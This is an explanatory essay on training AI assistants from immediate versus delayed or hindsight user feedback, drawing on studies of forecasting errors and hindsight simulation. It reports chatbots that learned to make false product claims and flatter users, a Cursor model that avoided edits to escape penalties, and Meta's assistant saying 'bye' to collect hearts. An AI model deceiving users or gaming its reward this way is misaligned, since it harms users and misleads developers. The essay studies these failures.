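In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues, who mostly work at Google, argue that developers pay too much attention to what users prefer in the moment. They reason that users can reward relief, company and saved time because they notice these benefits during the conversation. Ratings don't capture the loss of a skill or a friendship, because it builds up over hundreds of conversations, each of which may deserve its good rating.

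For example, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made them more productive but gradually eroded their expertise. No single rating could have revealed this pattern. But much of their evidence concerns the effects of using AI, and they accept that training methods are not the only cause. The evidence does not establish that a different reward would have prevented the harm.

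In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the narrower proposal that AI companies offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. One reason is that people act on what assistants tell them. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that after a 20-minute conversation with an AI system, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Anderson and colleagues add that following such advice did not improve people's wellbeing.

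They also accept that immediate ratings work well when users can tell straight away whether the assistant succeeded, such as whether an explanation is clear or a program runs. These ratings cost little to collect, and the developer of a popular assistant can gather them in large numbers.

Later outcomes are much harder to learn from. Suppose one style of answer makes users feel half a standard deviation better at the end of a conversation, but only 0.05 standard deviations better a month later. Researchers need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first effect at the usual significance threshold, and about 6,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the second. They also have to keep in touch with everyone for a month.

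Even then, developers would know only that the style helped overall. A user who feels better in June may have had 40 conversations since May, as well as a holiday and a pay rise. Anderson and colleagues call the difficulty of tracing a distant result to its cause a credit-assignment problem. A thumbs-up, by contrast, applies to one answer, so developers know what to reinforce.

There is also a moral case for using immediate ratings. A user who wants sympathy tonight may know that it will not change her life. A company that overrules her for what it believes is her own good is being paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings they found might partly reflect a genuine wish to let someone else decide.

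Anderson and colleagues try to meet this objection by letting users choose whether to use the mode, explaining why the assistant disagrees, and letting users overrule it. Users can therefore refuse the new mode, but the standard assistant stays the same. Many people who would benefit from more candour may never turn the new mode on, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the sycophantic system after trying the alternatives.

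Some immediate ratings are stable over time. In the month-long British trial, the friendlier and colder versions scored about the same for helpfulness at the start and at the end, while the difference in engagement shrank by 62%. But in the American trial, people also rated the sycophantic system as more helpful, so asking them whether an answer was helpful, instead of whether they enjoyed it, would still have rewarded flattery.

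## Does feedback given after the consequences correct the error?

Developers can collect hindsight ratings by waiting for the real outcome and asking the user to rate the advice again, or by showing a rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In experiments with a simulated shop, hindsight ratings greatly reduced the harm an assistant learned to do by making false promises. Those experiments did not test whether hindsight also corrects mistaken predictions of how an outcome will feel.

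### What a false promise can change

Liang and colleagues, at Princeton, call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It rests on the difference between foresight value and hindsight value. Let $a(y)$ be what the user does after reading answer $y$, and let $v(s,a)$ be the total benefit she gets from doing $a$ if the facts are $s$. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{foresight}(y)=\sum_s b(s\mid y)\,v\big(s,a(y)\big),\qquad \text{hindsight}(y)=\sum_s w(s)\,v\big(s,a(y)\big).$$

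Here $b(s \mid y)$ is the probability she gives to $s$ after reading the answer, and $w(s)$ is the probability according to a world model, a separate model that predicts outcomes. The answer can raise either foresight value or hindsight value by changing what she does, but if it changes only what she believes, it can raise only foresight value.

Suppose the new car has a 30% chance of fitting in the buyer's garage. Buying it is worth 10 to her if it fits and −10 if it doesn't, and keeping her old car is worth 0. The last two columns give the hindsight value under a world model that correctly estimates the chance of a fit at 30% and under one that overestimates it at 45%.

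| The assistant tells her | Chance she believes | She | Foresight | Hindsight (30%) | Hindsight (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It may well not fit | 30% | keeps her old car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It should fit | 90% | buys | 8 | −4 | −1 |
| It will certainly fit | 95% | buys | 9 | −4 | −1 |

An immediate rating follows the foresight column, so the assistant scores higher when it sounds more confident. In hindsight, extra confidence does not raise the score, and the honest answer scores highest even with the inaccurate world model. This is why Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome can help even when it is wrong. The world model's mistakes do not depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant cannot raise its score by deceiving the user more.

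For the argument to hold, developers must keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt when it predicts whether the car will fit. Otherwise the assistant's claims might distort the model's prediction as well as hers. The simulation still needs the conversation to predict whether she will buy.

The correction works only if the world model is accurate enough. If it estimated the chance of a fit at 60%, buying would have a hindsight value of 2 and the false answer would score higher than the honest one. Exaggerating further would still not raise the assistant's reward, but the assistant would learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates.

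### How far ahead the rater has to see

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how long the simulation has to run. Like the formula in *EmoLLM*, it assumes limits on the benefit at each step (here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$) and a discount factor $\gamma$. It also assumes that the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with slope $k$. If she sees $N$ steps of consequences, the probability that she prefers one course of events to another lies within the range

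$$\sigma\!\left(k\left[\Delta R \;\pm\; \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right]\right),$$

where $\Delta R$ is the true difference in long-run benefit. The second term is the most that the unseen future could change the comparison. It shrinks as $N$ grows, so with enough hindsight her choices come as close as we like to those of someone who has seen everything.

Getting enough hindsight can take a long time. Suppose each step is a day, each day's benefit lies between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The long-run benefits of two choices can then differ by at most 100. After 30 days of hindsight, the unseen future could still shift the comparison by 73, and after a year by 2.5. These are worst cases, but a month of hindsight guarantees little about a choice that matters for years.

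The theorem covers only the error from stopping the simulation early. It assumes that the rater sees accurate consequences and values them correctly, so it doesn't cover world model mistakes or affective forecasting errors. The support for using imperfect simulations comes from the argument about false promises and from experiments.

### Training a shop assistant

The researchers trained chatbots to recommend products, restaurants and online courses. In each task, a customer chooses one of three options or leaves without buying. Every option has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The customer has to ask the chatbot about the features, and the chatbot's list of them has some blank entries. She has one absolute requirement, and in some versions she also wants the cheapest option that meets it.

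True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if her purchase doesn't meet her requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, if she needs 8K resolution and the two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, her utility is 1 if she buys the cheaper one and 0.77 if she buys the more expensive one.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, took the place of human customers in training. It talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy, and chose the shop with the better service. For immediate feedback, it made this last choice right after the conversations. For hindsight feedback, it received a simulated outcome before choosing, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons per task.

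The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, a small and now old model, after reinforcement learning. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with Llama-3.1-70B as world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. By the end, customers gave almost perfect ratings to a chatbot that left them much worse off than if they had walked out. Satisfaction and utility diverged in the same way in the restaurant and course tasks.

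The bottom row is the best evidence that an imperfect simulation can help. The assistant's own model was much smaller and predicted outcomes less accurately, but utility stayed above zero. But the experiment used only two world models, and it is much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than whether someone should change careers.

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted the false promises. They varied the chatbot's information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. When the information didn't mention the feature, training on immediate feedback raised the share of responses claiming that the product had it from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the information showed that the feature was missing, training raised the share of false claims from 11.8% to 67.9%.

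The researchers also estimated what the chatbot "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mostly preserved its ability to identify the facts but made its claims depend less on them. Similarly, the models that learned to endorse people at fault could still identify who was at fault.

Hindsight feedback can also miss an error if the person never discovers it. In one example in *RLHS*, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told her that only the $950 one did, and she bought it. Her purchase met the requirement, so the simulated outcome gave her no reason to complain, and she never learned that she could have saved $180.

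The researchers call this partial hindsight, because the customer learns only about the product she bought. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives her full information about every option. Real users usually have only partial hindsight, since someone who takes a job seldom finds out what the job they turned down would have been like.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose questions to ask a chatbot about three products. A version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback had written the answers in advance. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers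 chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. Their hindsight ratings differed by more than a point, or about 0.8 standard deviations. People who gave higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained on hindsight also tended to get higher true utility, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the other chatbot.

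This is strong evidence about the chatbots but weaker evidence about the simulated customer that trained them. In a separate check, groups of 30 people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B every time. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%, and a majority vote doesn't show how many of the 30 disagreed.

### Knowing the outcome and knowing the feeling

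The shoppers learned only whether the product met a requirement the researchers had given them. Those who lowered their ratings had believed something false about the product, so the study shows that hindsight can correct outcome misprediction. It doesn't test impact bias, because nobody took a television home and the typical session lasted about five minutes.

Hindsight simulation replaces the rater's guess about what will happen with the world model's prediction. She still has to judge how much the outcome will be worth to her, so she can make an affective forecasting error.

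Hindsight could even make this error worse, though no one has tested this. Someone who has just learned that her television lacks 8K resolution is thinking about that flaw, but she might hardly notice it in her living room. If focalism leads raters to exaggerate how much a revealed flaw will matter, a reward model trained on their ratings will penalise the flaw too heavily.

A developer could simulate the later feelings too, but the simulated feelings would be another affective forecast, this time by a language model. If this world model predicts that the pleasure of the theme park will last as long as the rater expects, the assistant will still learn to recommend the park over the choir. Keeping the simulation separate from the conversation protects against manipulation, because the world model never receives any extravagant claims the assistant makes about the rides, but it does not correct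 the world model's own errors.

### Rating the same answer two days later

Real hindsight ratings avoid this problem, at least for the period before the user gives them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension built to collect them. When a user finishes a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE prompts them to rate it. It then monitors their Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation. When one appears, BITE displays the old conversation and prompts them to rate it again.

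Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and the participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the ratings changed on a five-point scale.

| Rating | Times raised | Times lowered | Average change | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
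| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

People thought less of the answers the second time on every measure, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. Five independent tests with no real effects would have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05, so the p-value of .045 for trust is weak evidence.

The other $p$-values also suggest that there is little data. All 29 changes in clarity were downward. If they were independent, the $p$-value would be far below one in a million. The usual approximation for this test gives .068 when there are only four differences, all in the same direction. The researchers probably averaged each person's ratings before running the test. This is sensible when people answer repeatedly, but it leaves at most eight data points.

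The study also cannot establish why the ratings fell, because it had no comparison group who rated a conversation again without any related event. Ratings that start high have more room to fall than to rise, and being asked twice may itself make people more critical. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the assistant agreed with her. Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat their results as exploratory and use the matching email only as a cue, since it does not prove that the user acted on the advice.

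The interviews show more clearly what people learn afterwards. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then found out it had been repealed. Another needed YouTube to follow a recipe and was disappointed by the meal. A third raised his rating after reading some papers on the subject. Most of these discoveries concern facts or usefulness. The disappointing meal comes closest to an affective forecasting error, but the recipe may simply have been bad, and that conversation was not among those rated through BITE.

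Larger studies have followed users over time without asking them to reconsider particular answers. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days, and the researchers asked whether they regretted sharing personal information. In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues recorded what participants did with the advice they received. As of December 2026, there appears to be no large published study in which users rate an answer, act on it, and then rate it again.

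### Systems that learn from later events

There also appears to be no published case of a language model trained on real users' delayed ratings of how they feel. Several companies do train on users' later behavior, which is easier to collect.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor trained its model on users' reactions to its work. In a live comparison, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. A programmer who keeps an edit has had some chance to see whether it works, so this feedback involves less guesswork than a thumbs-up.

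Feedback given after the consequences can still be exploited. At one point, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Most feedback also arrived within an hour, which is long enough to find a bug but too short to find out whether the program was worth building.

Spotify works with much longer delays. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. Waiting 60 days for every result would make the system useless for new shows, so their method predicts the 60-day total from the days observed so far and updates the prediction as more data arrives. It learns from older shows how well early listening predicts later listening. The method produced large benefits in a live test, and Spotify adopted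 it.

This is learning from delayed outcomes, but the outcome measured is how much people listen. Someone may return to a podcast out of habit, and a person who got what she needed from an assistant may have no reason to come back.

Meta used a later outcome only to choose which immediate signal to train on. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among new users, a 10-point increase in the share of heart reactions they gave on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later. The researchers then trained Meta's assistant to earn hearts, and the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts.

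That version also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Sometimes it said goodbye when the user had just arrived. Before the training, hearts had predicted whether people stayed, but a goodbye that attracts a heart gives users no reason to come back. The reported gains are in hearts, not in how many users stayed, so they do not establish a longer-term benefit.

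### What it costs to wait

By the time a delayed rating arrives, the model it describes may have been replaced. Cursor could release a new version of its model every five hours, partly so that the model learned from its own recent behaviour. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's behaviour would be harder and would increase the risk of over-optimisation. With a release every five hours, a rating given six months later would describe a model almost 900 versions old. The developer might still learn something useful from it about advice in general, but would have to work out whether the lesson applied to the current model.

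Many users never reply to requests for feedback. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, and 439 of them (37%) responded again about a year later. These participants had volunteered for research. In ordinary use, replies are far rarer, even without a delay. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the video platform Kuaishou shows a one-click satisfaction question on about 0.5% of views and that users answer fewer than 2% of those questions, which amounts to less than one answer per 10,000 views.

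Missing replies distort the feedback most when they depend on how the advice turned out. Suppose 40% of people who follow answer A are glad they did, compared with 50% for answer B. If A's failures drive people away from the app, 60% of its satisfied users might reply later but only 20% of its dissatisfied users. Two thirds of the replies about A would then be favourable. If B's satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to reply, half of the replies about B will be favourable, and the reward model will wrongly learn that A is better. *Living with AI Companions* uses a statistical correction for people who drop out, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who never answered.

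When a reply does arrive, developers still face the credit-assignment problem of working out which part of the conversation caused it. Even immediate ratings have this problem to some extent. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots in commercial use, people tend to reward the final answer and overlook a useful clarifying question that came before it. Models trained to predict users' reactions also rely too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

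The car buyer cannot live the same six months again with her old car, but a simulation can replay the same period to isolate the effect of one decision. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) does this with a model running a simulated business where the results of a decision arrive later. It restores the same morning four times, lets the model act differently, and keeps the future random events identical, so any difference in the results must come from what the model did.

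Privacy is the remaining problem, because a system needs information about a user's life to request feedback at the right moment. BITE reads the user's conversations and the emails she opens, and records the websites she visits. It stores the browsing record on her computer and requests permission each time before sharing any of it, for a specific period and purpose. Most of the eight participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web pages.

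A developer could ask less of users by letting them decide when to report back, but would then hear mainly from those with a strong reason to write. The most informative follow-ups would also be among the most intrusive, because they concern break-ups, illnesses and money. Over BITE's two weeks, 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework.

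## Can better questions or a statistical correction reduce the error?

Developers who cannot follow every user for months can instead change what they ask raters, or collect later reports from a few users and use them to correct everyone else's ratings. Psychologists have tested several alternative questions on people, with mixed results. As of December 2026, no published reward model appears to use any of these methods to correct forecasts of feelings, so their value in training is mostly inferred from the human studies.

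### Asking people who have been there

The car buyer could predict her happiness from a brochure or ask someone who has owned the car for six months. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) describes two experiments in which Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson tested which approach works better.

In one experiment, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some had the man's profile and photograph, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the other woman's report halved the error. In the other, 88 students predicted how they would feel if a personality test gave them an unflattering label. Those who knew only how another student had reacted made errors 63% smaller than those who had read what the labels meant.

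The women enjoyed the speed dates more than they had expected, so their error was not impact bias. Another person's report covers both what happened and how it felt, so it can reduce both outcome misprediction and affective forecasting errors. Researchers cannot tell from the improvement which error has shrunk, but this may not matter to developers who only want a better label.

The method depends on how much people differ. Suppose people's actual feelings after an event have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and a typical member of the group predicts her own feeling from the average of $n$ other people's reports. Her expected squared error is

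$$\tau^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

If she relies on her imagination instead, and her forecasts are too high by $b$ on average with a random error of standard deviation $s$, her expected squared error is $b^2+s^2$. Suppose $\tau$ is 1.5 and $s$ is 1. If she overestimates by 2 points on average, her own forecast has an expected squared error of 5, compared with 4.5 for one stranger's report and 2.5 for the average of ten. If she overestimates by only 1 point, her own forecast has an expected squared error of 2, which is lower than that of the average of any number of strangers' reports.

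Differences between people matter less to a developer training one reward model for many users, because the developer only needs to predict the average feeling. They matter more if the same answer helps some users and harms others. In He and Bond (2013), product ratings became much less useful for forecasting when the reviewer's tastes differed from the reader's, while written comments kept most of their value. A developer might therefore want people's explanations as well as their scores. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) presents evidence that a stranger's reaction can be as useful as a friend's.

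The simplest way to use such reports would be to show them to raters, but raters would probably give them too little weight. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, asked people to imagine living with kidney disease for a year and analysed 591 replies. Ten people who had the disease had reported an average happiness of 6.5 out of 9. People who read only a description of the disease and its treatment predicted 3.83. Adding the patients' average to the description raised the prediction to 4.36, about a fifth of the way to 6.5. People who were given the average without the description or the name of the disease predicted 5.69.

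Nobody in the study developed kidney disease, so 6.5 is only an estimate of how they would have felt. In a later experiment, people discounted the reports even when told that the average came from 1,000 patients, so the small sample was not the reason. Most of the women on the speed dates also thought the profile was the better guide.

A rater can hardly judge an answer without reading it, so developers cannot withhold the description. They would do better to use the reports as labels. However, people who report on a car chose to buy it, and people who followed advice to resign may have had more savings than those who ignored it. To avoid this selection bias, a developer could assign answers at random and compare the later reports of everyone who received each answer, whether or not they followed it.

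### Side by side or one at a time

In RLHF, raters usually compare answers, but a user typically reads one answer and lives with one outcome. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argues that this kind of mismatch causes forecasting errors. When people compare two options, they notice differences of degree that will hardly affect them once they have only one.

In one study, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems. One group compared four sales figures and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy each would make them. The other students each considered only one figure.

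| Copies sold | Happiness, comparing all four | Happiness, considering only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Comparison changed which differences mattered most here. If it had exaggerated every difference equally, a reward model would still learn the right order. When students compared the figures, going from 80 copies to 240 added three times as much happiness as going from none to 80. When they considered one figure at a time, the first 80 copies added about seven times as much happiness as the next 160.

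Hsee and Zhang also tested real experiences, using chocolate instead of imaginary poems. Some students in China chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Among students who had no choice, those who wrote about a success rated the experience at 2.41 on a scale from −4 to +4, and those who wrote about a failure rated it at −0.71. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it.

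The evidence for this bias is mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people. The poem result replicated, but the experiment with lists of pleasant and unpleasant words did not consistently produce the bias. Hsee and Zhang found no bias when the outcome was a professor's grade for the poems instead of their sales, presumably because students know how good a B is without seeing an A next to it.

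Comparison may also draw attention away from what the options have in common. Coleman (2022), in a review for the Happier Lives Institute, describes this problem in the student housing study. The students expected the buildings, which differed a lot, to affect their happiness more than the people they would live with. Yet when researchers asked them directly, they said that the people mattered more. Similarly, a rater comparing two holiday plans may prefer the one with the larger hotel room and overlook the 5 a.m. flight in both. The rater's ranking might still be right, but the reward model would learn too little about early flights.

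Judging one answer at a time has its own errors. Hsee (1998) found that when people judged two sets of dishes separately, they valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When they saw the sets together, they valued the larger set more. Similarly, a rater who sees only one answer may mark it down for an obvious typo but miss that it leaves out half the relevant facts.

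Comparison also cancels out differences in how raters use a scale. Suppose one answer is truly half a point better than another, raters' personal standards vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each rating has a random error of 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer needs about 63 raters if each judges both answers, but about 200 per answer if each judges only one. Comparison may matter even more for language models, whose ratings barely distinguished a £1 win from a £10 win when each was rated alone.

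A reasonable compromise is to use comparisons for qualities raters can check in the text, such as accuracy, and separate ratings for predicted feelings. The same rater could judge the two answers on different days, which would still cancel out her personal standards. This might work even if she remembers the other answer, since students in the chocolate experiment who had compared both options before choosing were also happier if they had chosen to write about a success.

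Developers already train on some separate ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks, but these do not test the idea because nobody asks users to predict how they will feel later.

### The rest of the user's week

The listing exercise that made football fans' forecasts milder would be easy to adapt for raters. Before judging advice about a car, a rater could write down what the buyer will probably be doing on an ordinary Tuesday in six months. A hired rater would have to make up most of these details, so users may be better suited to the exercise.

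Broadening people's attention may work less well for serious events. Walsh and Ayton describe research by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson in which exercises designed to do this did little to correct forecasts about disability, but exercises that drew attention to how people adapt worked better. In a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, Gilbert's team called attempts to improve people's imagination disappointing, because some had failed and others had worked only in limited circumstances.

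A rater could therefore consider both what else will fill the user's week and how the user will get used to the outcome. But telling raters to make every forecast less extreme would be a mistake, because people sometimes underestimate how strongly they will feel. According to *Bias in Predicted and Remembered Emotion*, the direction of the error depends on how people's attention and their view of the event change over time.

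Developers also have to decide which feeling they are asking about. Clarifying the usual question about general happiness removed about two thirds of the error among students with disappointing exam grades. Lench and colleagues found that errors about the strength of a feeling came from changes in how important the event seemed, while errors about frequency came from changes in how often people thought about it. A single question about happiness mixes these together, but a rater judging advice to buy the car could answer them separately:

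- How does the buyer probably feel about this answer now?
- In six months, how happy will she be about the car when she thinks about it?
- On how many days a week will she think about it?
- How satisfied will she be with her life in general?

The first question lets people record a passing feeling, so the feeling is less likely to influence their other answers. People are fairly good at the kind of forecast in the second question and bad at the kinds in the third and fourth. A developer could then trust some answers more than others, or replace the rater's estimate of frequency with data from car owners.

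The question should also specify whose feelings the rater is predicting. People seem to forecast differently for themselves and for others, but the evidence conflicts. *"How long will I suffer?" versus "How long will you suffer?"* reports that people expect others, especially strangers, to take longer to recover from bad events because they do not know how others cope. Walsh and Ayton cite their own earlier finding that people expect illness to reduce their own happiness more than other people's. So a developer cannot assume that asking raters to imagine themselves in the user's place will reduce the error.

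### Why raters do not learn on their own

Hired raters usually can't improve their forecasts with practice, because they don't find out what happened to the user. Even people who experience the outcome themselves often fail to notice that their forecasts were wrong.

Meyvis, Ratner and Levav's *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (2010) offers an explanation based on five studies, including one of a Super Bowl defeat and others of a presidential election. When people tried to remember their forecasts, they started from their current feelings, so they recalled predictions close to what they had actually felt and underestimated how wrong they had been. Medical Xpress' *After good or bad events, people forget how they thought they'd feel* (2010) quotes Meyvis predicting that fans of the losing team would expect to be just as devastated next time.

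The people who misremembered their forecasts most were the least likely to adjust later ones, and reminding people of their forecasts helped them learn. This suggests a simple way to train raters. The developer records each forecast, gets a later report from the user, and shows the rater both numbers. Raters could also practise on old cases whose results the developer already knows.

Feedback may not remove the whole error. Ricardo (2026), in *Learning from Experience*, gave 208 students false scores on a word puzzle and asked how they felt, then had them predict their reactions to a second puzzle. After good news, their new forecasts moved towards what they had felt but stayed closer to their original forecasts. After bad news, the new forecasts were not reliably closer to the original ones than to what they had felt. The second puzzle followed almost immediately, so this short student project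 cannot show whether a lesson about one kind of event lasts or applies to another.

A developer who has enough later reports to teach raters could also use them to correct the ratings directly.

### Correcting 10,000 ratings with 500 later ones

Suppose a developer has 10,000 immediate ratings, from 1 to 10, of advice about large purchases. Half are for encouraging answers and half are for cautious ones. Six months later, the developer asks 250 randomly chosen users from each group how they feel. Assume for now that everyone replies.

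Within each group, both ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the correlation between them is 0.5. A user who gave one extra point at the time therefore gives half a point more later, on average. By chance, the users who received a follow-up may have been unusually satisfied or dissatisfied at the start. The developer can adjust for this with

$$\text{corrected average} = \bar z_{\text{sample}} + b\,\big(\bar s_{\text{all}} - \bar s_{\text{sample}}\big),$$

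where $\bar z$ is an average later rating, $\bar s$ is an average immediate rating, and $b$ is the slope, here 0.5.

| Average rating | Encouraging | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, all 5,000 users | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Immediate, the 250 in the sample | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Later, the 250 in the sample | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Later, corrected | 5.5 | 6.1 |

Encouragement scores 1 point higher than caution in the immediate ratings, but 0.6 points lower in the corrected ones, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.9 for that gap. The developer can now predict a later rating for each of the other 9,500 conversations and train the reward model on those predictions.

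If the immediate and later ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 immediate ratings improve the estimate about as much as 156 additional later ratings would, so most of the information still comes from the 500 later ratings. With a correlation of 0.9, the immediate ratings would improve the estimate about as much as 1,670 additional later ratings.

Statisticians call an early measure that stands in for a later result a surrogate outcome. It works only if people with the same early measure later have the same average result, whatever treatment they received. The immediate rating doesn't meet this condition, because an encouraging answer rated 7 leads to a worse later feeling than a cautious answer rated 7. If the developer ignored the type of answer and predicted later feelings from the immediate ratings alone, the predictions would be 0.4 points higher for the encouraging answers.

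The developer therefore has to include every feature that changes the relationship, which soon leaves too little data for each combination of features. If the 500 follow-ups cover 20 kinds of purchase equally, each kind has only about 12 follow-ups per type of answer. The standard error of the gap for any one kind is then about 0.7 points, which is larger than the gap.

Subtracting the average error from everyone's forecast is not enough either. In *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* (Villinger, Wahl and colleagues, 2020), 73 people predicted how much they would enjoy their meals over the next two weeks, then rated each meal on a 100-point scale. The average forecast was less than 1 point too low, so this correction would have changed almost nothing. But a person's forecast typically differed from their rating of a meal by 15.8 points. Some of that gap was unavoidable, since each person made one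 forecast for meals that varied. To predict each user's feelings, a developer needs to know more about that user. These individual errors can cancel out if the developer only wants to rank types of answer.

### When the unhappy users do not reply

Now suppose that some users ignore the follow-up. Among people who rated an encouraging answer 8, half later feel 7.5 and half feel 3.5, for an average of 5.5. If 50% of the happy users reply but only 20% of the unhappy ones do, the replies average 6.4. If replies are skewed the same way at every other immediate rating, but not for cautious answers, the corrected average for encouraging answers rises to about 6.4, which is again higher than the average for cautious ones.

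The developer cannot detect the mistake from the immediate ratings, because happy and unhappy users gave the same ones. Sending more follow-ups would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. If the developer knew the reply rates for each group, counting each happy reply twice and each unhappy reply five times would restore the average of 5.5. But the developer cannot calculate those rates without knowing how the people who never replied felt.

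Recommender systems use the same kind of weighting for an easier problem. They learn only from items they have shown, so an item can seem preferred just because it was shown often. *CALMRec* (Zhan, 2026) trains a recommender for delayed satisfaction and gives more weight to evidence from items that the old system rarely showed. The method is unbiased if the probabilities of showing each item are correct, every relevant item had some chance of appearing, and nothing outside the recorded history affected both what the system showed and how the user reacted. *CALMRec* also limits extreme weights, which makes the estimates more stable but can bring back some bias.

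In simulations, the full system produced 6% to 8% more long-term value than the best alternative, and removing the weighting significantly reduced its performance. Zhan could check these results because the simulated users' preferences were known. A recommender's operator can record how likely it was to show each item, but a developer has no such record of why a disappointed car buyer ignored an email.

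A small sample with few missing replies is therefore better than a large one with many. If 90% of users reply on a 10-point scale, the true average must lie within a range of 0.9 points, whatever the others would have answered. If 37% reply, as in the one-year survey of Character.AI users, the range is 5.7 points. The developer could pay 500 randomly chosen users to respond instead of emailing everyone.

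Training can also undermine the correction after the developer applies it. The 500 follow-ups cover answers from the old policy, but training will push the new policy toward answers with high predicted scores, including kinds that the old policy rarely gave. Heart reactions had predicted whether Meta's users would stay, until the assistant learned to get more of them by saying goodbye. The developer would need a new random sample of later ratings for each major version of the assistant, and each sample would take another six months.

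## Is a later report of feeling the right thing to train on?

The correction in the car example treats 500 later ratings as the truth and adjusts the other ratings to match. A user who reports how she feels after six months no longer has to forecast those months, but she may misremember them. She may also have got used to a bad outcome, or changed in ways the assistant encouraged. And she may care about things that do not affect her mood.

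### What people remember

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use the term experienced utility for the pleasure or pain of an outcome. A person can report it moment by moment, or look back and judge the whole episode, which gives its remembered utility. Assuming, among other things, that a neutral stretch of time adds nothing, they prove that the value of an episode should be the sum of its moment-by-moment utilities, measured on a suitable scale. Such a sum ranked the choir above the theme park.

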